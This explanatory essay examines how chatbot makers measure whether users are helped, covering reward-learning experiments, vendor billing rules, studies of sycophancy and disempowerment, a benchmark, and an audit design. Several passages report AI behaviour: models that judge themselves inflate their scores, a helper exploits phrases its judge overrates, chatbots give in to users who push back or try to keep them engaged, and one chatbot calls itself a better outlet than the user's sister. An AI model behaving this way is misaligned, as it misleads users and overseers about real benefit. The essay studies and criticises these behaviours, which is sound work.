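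Most runs were in a simulated online shop, where the smaller model started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score at first rose almost as fast, then fell. In the year-long runs, a version that also received the user's comments peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

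Kongsilp then used a separate model to read the users' reactions. This reader never changed during a run, so the shopping model could not alter how the reader judged it. But one version of the reader mistook politeness for approval. It gave full marks in one case where the shopping model had bought nothing and the user thanked it for trying to help and left. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after the shopping model learned from between one and three such failures on the first night.

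An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five runs that used it scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used the true outcome. But clear approval was rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

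Across 97 of the shop runs, those with a higher share of failures among their accepted attempts had lower final scores (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never accepted an attempt to train on.

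In the final experiment, the models handled customer service for airlines and shops. Customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the database, so although the reader interpreted their thanks correctly, 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. After training on this feedback, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its overall score, from 23% to 13%, so bad feedback wasn't the only problem.

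These models are tiny, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to a large chatbot. Kongsilp also designed the shop's polite users. The point about what users can see is more general, because even a model that read users perfectly couldn't get information from them that they don't have. A user knows whether she feels calmer tonight, so her thanks may be worth learning from, but she can't reliably tell whether the chatbot's advice about her marriage was sound.

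### A completion judgment that can be trained

None of these methods trains a model to judge when someone has had enough help. A developer could train one to do so by asking the person later and scoring the model's prediction of her answer. The numbers in the following illustration are all invented.

At the end of a conversation, a judge model outputs a probability that the person will report relief a week later. The developer asks her then, and records 1 if she reports relief and 0 if she doesn't. The judge's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the recorded number. Suppose 60% of people in her situation report relief.

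| Stated probability | Penalty if she reports relief | Penalty if she doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

If the true probability is p and the judge gives q, the average squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The judge can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the judge does best by giving the true probability. Thumbs-up ratings don't reward accuracy in this way, since a chatbot may earn one by confidently telling a user she is better, whether or not she is.

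The penalty is also lower for judges that distinguish between people with different chances of relief. A judge that gives everybody a probability of 0.6 is well *calibrated* if relief occurs 60% of the time, but its predictions can't be used to decide whom to stop helping. If half of these people have a 90% chance of relief and the other half 30%, a judge that gives each person the correct probability lowers the average penalty from 0.24 to 0.15.

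The judge needs to predict how likely the person is to feel better if the conversation stops now and how likely if it continues, because a high probability of relief isn't enough reason to stop. After a breakup, 85% of people might feel better in a week whether the conversation lasted ten minutes or two hours. To train both predictions, the developer could randomly end or continue some conversations where either would be reasonable. If the predictions were 0.60 for stopping and 0.61 for continuing, continuing would hardly be worth the person's time.

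Missing answers would distort the training, as they distort surveys about videos. If relieved people are more likely to reply to the follow-up, the judge will learn to be overconfident and end help too early.

### Why the judge needs its own reward

If one model both helps and judges, and the reward for both tasks is its stated probability of relief, training pushes that probability towards 1 however the person feels, because stating a higher probability always increases the reward. Using one model and one reward would otherwise be simpler.

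If the helper shared the judge's squared-error penalty, it would do well by making people reliably miserable. When a person has a 5% chance of relief and the judge predicts 5%, the average penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, compared with 0.24 for an equally accurate prediction about someone whose chance is 60%. Training should therefore reward the judge only for accuracy and the helper for how people fare.

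Kongsilp's results somewhat support this separation, since the models that judged themselves decayed while the better separate readers held up for longer. But the runs also differed in other ways, and the reader that counted politeness as approval shows that a separate reader can do just as much harm if it is wrong.

Even when the judge and the helper are separate models, a helper rewarded according to the judge's predictions will learn to use whatever phrases the judge overrates. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep collecting follow-up answers and retraining the judge as the helper changes, or base the helper's reward only on the follow-up answers. The second option is slower, and the helper could still learn to influence what people say a week later.

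### An opt-in wellbeing mode

In a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in, and could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or act as a coach who challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly say why, and users could overrule it.

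The main example is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Repeating it for weeks can keep her from facing the situation, but this would not lower the rating of any single reply. In a wellbeing mode, the assistant would point out the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different kind of help.

Anderson and colleagues suggest following up with users days or weeks later, first to evaluate the mode and then, if the follow-ups prove valid, to train it. The training signal that takes the most resources would come from comparing whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to. A signal that takes fewer would come from a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, much like the judge in the illustration. The one that takes the fewest would come from scoring single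 replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, but researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.

They offer no experiment showing that such a mode would work. Their case rests largely on the harms of current training and on trials in which people followed a chatbot's advice without lasting benefit. They also acknowledge the commercial obstacle that companies earn money from continued use even when a person would be better off with less.

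Some critics would change only the product, such as by adding a coach button, and not the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained to please would keep undermining the button. Others object that follow-ups are unreliable and intrude on privacy. Proponents reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already train on measures such as engagement, though no one checks how this affects people's lives.

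The more fundamental objection is that training an assistant to promote wellbeing is paternalistic. Somebody has to define wellbeing, and an assistant trained on that definition will push people towards it, perhaps against their wishes. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback, and be able to overrule the pushback or switch the mode off. They say they want to make the objective visible, not to enforce one moral doctrine.

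This answers the fear of coercion well, but it is less convincing about who sets the standard, because the user chooses the mode while the company chooses the questions that define success. Letting her state her goals at the start would help, but Carroll and colleagues' examples show that a person's first wishes can be unhealthy and her later ones can result from the system's influence. The freedom to overrule also has a drawback, since someone who asked for a coach on Monday may switch it off on Friday night, when she most wants reassurance, even if it is unlikely to help her then.

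Few people may switch the mode on, judging by how rarely social media users change their settings. A company could make it the default for emotional conversations, but then it would no longer be opt-in. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when they have a choice, and they want outsiders to be able to audit what each mode is actually optimised for.

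## Auditing a system's claim that the person is better

An auditor would first ask what rule a company uses to decide that its chatbot has helped someone. The rules are clearest for customer-support chatbots, because some makers charge for each solved problem and so have to define "solved" in writing. Several of these definitions count a customer who says nothing as satisfied.

### Silence as success

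Intercom charges its business clients $0.99 for each conversation that its support chatbot, Fin, resolves. A customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "Ok thanks". If the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, Intercom records an "assumed resolution" and charges the same amount. It also charges when customers leave because the answer frustrated them, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them over to a person.

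Intercom doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But a customer who emails or phones instead won't trigger the cancellation, as a forum user pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Clients can also have Fin collect some details before it passes a customer to a human. If the customer gives up at that stage, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved, even if she had asked for a human.

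SparrowDesk, another vendor, also bills when a customer has been silent for 24 hours. Zendesk used to count some automatic email replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor the client's staff wrote back within 72 hours, so a customer waiting three days for a human answer could have counted as a success. Zendesk explained in *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* that more than 90% of requests are resolved within 72 hours and that many satisfied customers never click the button to confirm it. Both points may be true, but neither shows that a particular silent customer is satisfied.

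Zendesk changed its rules in May 2026.

| Company | Status of a customer who goes silent after an answer | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Resolved | $0.99, cancelled if she returns to the same conversation |
| SparrowDesk | Resolved after 24 hours | Counts towards the bill |
| Zendesk | After 72 hours, "verified" if a language model judges from the text that the request was met, otherwise "contained" | Only "verified" conversations use up the client's allowance |

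Zendesk argues in its marketing that a conversation isn't resolved just because it ends, and under its new rules it no longer charges a client just because the customer stopped replying. But the language model judges only from the conversation, which doesn't show what happened afterwards. If the chatbot told a customer that her refund was on its way, the model would probably pass the conversation whether or not the money arrived. Zendesk also stands to earn more when more conversations pass, which is a good reason for someone else to check the results.

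Text is a limited guide even to how satisfied someone is when the conversation ends. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, had a language model read transcripts of about 2,100 conversations and predict how people had rated them on a five-point scale. When two conversations had different ratings, the model gave the better-rated one a higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second program used only patterns such as how much the assistant repeated itself, how long it took to reply and how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal. It did about as well, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80%.

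In one of their examples, an assistant names the wrong television episode, replies slowly and then fails to find the right one. The user changes the subject and soon leaves with "Thanks for talking to me." Any rule that treats thanks as confirmation would probably record this as a success. Openlayer, which sells tools for testing AI systems, offers a language-model judge that treats acknowledgment and the absence of repeated requests as signs of satisfaction.

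### Leaving and coming back

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

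Intercom thus treats a customer's return to the same conversation as a sign of failure, while OpenAI treats a user's return as a sign of success. Both can be reasonable. Someone who brings a new question every week probably found the last answer useful, but someone who comes back every night about the same breakup may be getting comfort that wears off by morning. If she recovers and stops visiting, the return rate falls. To distinguish these cases, a company would have to look at what people return for, and ask some of those who don't return how they are.

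OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminder shown in its announcement has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither lets a user say that she wants to stop because the conversation is upsetting her. OpenAI doesn't say it counts these clicks as successes, but they would be poor evidence that a user is better off.

### What transcripts leave out

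Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 conversations in which people wanted things like advice, counselling or company from the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic filtered these from about 4.5 million conversations, and software rated the feelings users expressed, from very negative to very positive. In conversations with at least six user messages, Anthropic compared the first three with the last three and found that people typically expressed slightly more positive feelings at the end.

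Anthropic warns that this measure captures people's language, not their emotional states or any lasting benefit. People may describe a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral words later, which would look like improvement even if they felt the same. The six-message minimum also excludes anyone who gave up after two unhelpful replies.

A transcript is better evidence of how the chatbot behaved. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to look for excessive agreement or praise in about 38,000 conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. The grader found it in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 18% of those where users pushed back against Claude. Some of the users who pushed back may therefore have left contented because Claude gave way.

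Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It also has little information about what people did next, and it proposes interviewing them afterwards.

Users' ratings don't make up for this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential.

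Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted against her own values. Some users, for example, had sent a former partner a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

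The researchers know about that regret only because those users told Claude about it in the same conversation. Someone who sent the message, lost the relationship and never reopened the chat would leave a transcript that ends with her thanking Claude for the draft, so Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low.

Given the high ratings, a thumbs-up is a poor way to check the conversations that most need checking. The ratings don't prove that people like being misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

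### Scoring the chatbot's behaviour

Developers can also test a chatbot's behaviour without waiting for real users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a project from MIT and other institutions, draws on 26 benchmarks to define 809 metrics. Each describes something a chatbot should or shouldn't do. For instance, it should encourage healthy relationships with other people, and shouldn't present itself as the only one who understands the user.

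For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model then played the user for up to six turns and tried to push the chatbot into failing. A third model read the conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. Each of the ten chatbots had six conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540.

The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for that. A chatbot passes the metric most relevant to stopping if it doesn't try to keep the user talking or bring them back, which happened in 1.7% of conversations, or one in 60. In another test, a simulated user who felt unheard by their sister pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her, and it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than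 a flawed human conversation".

ImpactBench scores what chatbots say to simulated users, who have no distress to relieve. A chatbot could pass every metric and leave real people no better off, and a reply that fails a metric might still comfort someone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call the metrics proxies and say that passing one about users' independence doesn't show that users become more independent. The failure rates also don't estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures.

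The judge model agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That is reasonable agreement about what a chatbot did, but the experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 metrics. On the four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. Some of these behaviours are evidently hard to define, so a more accurate judge wouldn't settle every case.

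The project's website presents the results as a "nutrition label", on which one chatbot gets a B- for "Overall Impact". A parent could easily mistake that for a measure of how the chatbot affects its users. The scores are more useful to a developer who wants to find bad behavior before release, since the test is repeatable and uses the same scenarios for every chatbot.

### An audit, step by step

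To find out whether people are better, someone has to ask them. Suppose an auditor is examining a chatbot that helps people after a breakup and marks a conversation complete when it estimates that the user has had enough help.

The auditor first writes down the claim she will test, such as "users feel relief a week after the chatbot marks their conversation complete", and the question she will ask users. This prevents anyone from trying several questions and reporting the most flattering one. The question should be a held-out measure, meaning the company has never trained the chatbot on it. It should ask how the person feels now rather than whether the chatbot helped, because people in the AI Security Institute's trial gave a chatbot credit that their wellbeing scores didn't support.

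Next, the auditor contacts 500 users, chosen at random from the 10,000 whose conversations the chatbot has marked complete. Of the 300 who answer, 240 report relief. The company could truthfully announce that 80% of respondents reported relief, but the share of all 500 who felt relief also depends on the 200 who didn't answer.

| Assumption about the 200 who didn't answer | People relieved, out of 500 | Share |
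|---|---|---|
| None felt relief | 240 | 48% |
| Half as likely to feel relief as those who answered | 320 | 64% |
| Equally likely | 400 | 80% |
| All felt relief | 440 | 88% |

Without further information, the auditor can say only that between 48% and 88% of the 500 sampled users are better. For all 10,000 users, the range is about 44% to 91%, because a random sample may differ from the rest. Contacting 5,000 people would shrink this sampling error, but if the same proportion answered, the 48% to 88% range would remain.

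The auditor would do better to spend the money on the people who didn't answer. Suppose she picks 50 of the 200 at random and tries harder to reach them, perhaps by telephone or with a small payment. Forty answer, and 20 of them report relief. Between 20 and 30 of the 50 are therefore relieved, which suggests 80 to 120 of the 200. The range for all 500 narrows to between 64% and 72%, plus a fairly large sampling error because she followed up with only 50 people.

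Even with a reliable figure of 70%, the auditor would need a comparison group to show that the chatbot helped. If 80% of users and 75% of similar people without the chatbot reported relief, the chatbot would have helped about one person in 20. The auditor would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

Withholding help from distressed people to measure its effect is hard to justify, but the auditor can test the chatbot's decisions about when to stop helping. When the chatbot is about to mark a conversation complete, it could end a random half of these conversations and offer more help in the others. If people offered more help report more relief a week later, the chatbot has been stopping too early. When it would normally continue, it could suggest stopping to a random half of the users who are in no danger. If they do as well as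 the other half, it has been continuing longer than necessary.

Some users come back every evening, so they never appear among the completed conversations. The auditor could schedule pauses for them, as doctors did with sedation. Volunteers would take a randomly chosen week off and answer the same question before, during and after it. If they feel no worse on average, many of them may no longer need the chatbot. If they feel worse, the chatbot may have been helping, or they may miss the habit, so the auditor should check whether the discomfort fades. She should exclude anyone at risk of self-harm and let participants end the pause at any time.

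The auditor also needs to check subgroups, because the average can hide a group that the chatbot serves badly. Suppose 240 of the 300 respondents are fluent in the chatbot's main language, and 216 of them report relief, which is 90%. Only 24 of the other 60 do, which is 40%, but the overall figure is 80%. With just 60 people, that 40% could be off by about 12 points either way, so she should contact more people from small groups. She should also compare response rates, since a group that rarely answers has little effect on the average.

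Finally, she compares the chatbot's stated confidence with the results. It had given 200 of the respondents a 95% chance of relief and the other 100 an 85% chance.

| Stated chance of relief | Respondents | Reported relief | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| 85% | 100 | 64 | 64% |

The chatbot is overconfident about both groups, but the error matters more for the second. If the 83% threshold from the nurse's example also applies here, the chatbot was right to stop helping the first group but should have kept helping the second. A developer could correct the overconfidence by retraining the chatbot's predictions against people's later answers, though the auditor would then need a fresh sample to check the correction.

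Nobody whose income depends on the result should choose the sample or score the answers.

### Privacy and the burden of asking

Asking people how they are can harm them. Someone else might see a message like "Are you feeling better about the breakup?" on the recipient's phone. The message might also upset a recipient who had stopped thinking about the breakup. And if the recipient replies that she is desperate, someone has to be ready to respond, which an automated survey can't do by itself.

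Follow-up also conflicts with some ways of protecting privacy. Sharma and colleagues used software to classify and summarise conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. Privacy restrictions limited the analysis to one conversation at a time, so the researchers could not see whether the same person came back a month later in a worse state. To find that out, an auditor must keep some link between a conversation and a person, possibly for weeks.

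The company can reduce the risk by asking permission at the end of a conversation, sending a neutral notification, and storing the answer separately from the transcript. It should delete the link between the two once the audit is over. Asking permission can bias the audit, though, because people who agree may be doing better than those who refuse. The auditor should therefore include refusals in the total and count them as missing answers.

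People will answer many questions if they have agreed to in advance. CloudResearch's *How OpenAI Ran a Month-Long Study with a Thousand Participants* describes the recruitment for Fang and colleagues' trial, in which participants had 28 daily check-ins, four weekly surveys and two longer assessments. More than 80% stayed to the end. But they had signed up for a study, unlike someone who opens a chatbot at midnight because she can't sleep.

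A random sample also spares most users from being questioned, since the auditor in the example asked only 500 of the 10,000 people. A single question, asked a week later, is probably as much as most users would put up with. More frequent questions could also change the answers, as they may have done in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study.

### What the law requires

No major law requires a general-purpose chatbot company to show that its users are better off. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an audit of wellbeing. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must also take steps to reduce those risks,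 pay for an independent yearly audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

These duties concern harm, so a platform doesn't have to show any benefit. The Act also doesn't prescribe a measure of wellbeing, so a company has considerable freedom to choose one on which it does well. The rules cover a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine and is large enough.

A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must, at least every three hours, tell the user to take a break and remind them that it isn't human. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count shows how often the chatbot gave out a helpline, but not whether anyone called it or felt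 safer afterwards. The law exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, so it doesn't affect companies that bill for a conversation when the customer stops replying.

Built In, a technology news site, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into how AI companies measure, test and monitor harm to minors. The investigation may reveal what the companies measure, but it doesn't set a standard for them to meet.

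Medicine has stricter standards for measuring how people feel. In its 2009 guidance on manufacturers' claims about medical products, the FDA defined a patient-reported outcome as a report that comes directly from the patient, without interpretation by anyone else. A language model's reading of a transcript wouldn't qualify, and neither would a pain score a nurse inferred from a remark like "a bit sore".

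The FDA's guidance calls for evidence that patients understand the questions and that the questions cover what matters to them. Answers should stay much the same while a patient's condition is stable and change when it changes. The FDA also prefers questions about the present or the recent past. A company can usually avoid these standards by selling its chatbot for general wellness rather than as a treatment for an illness, even if people use it for the same distress.
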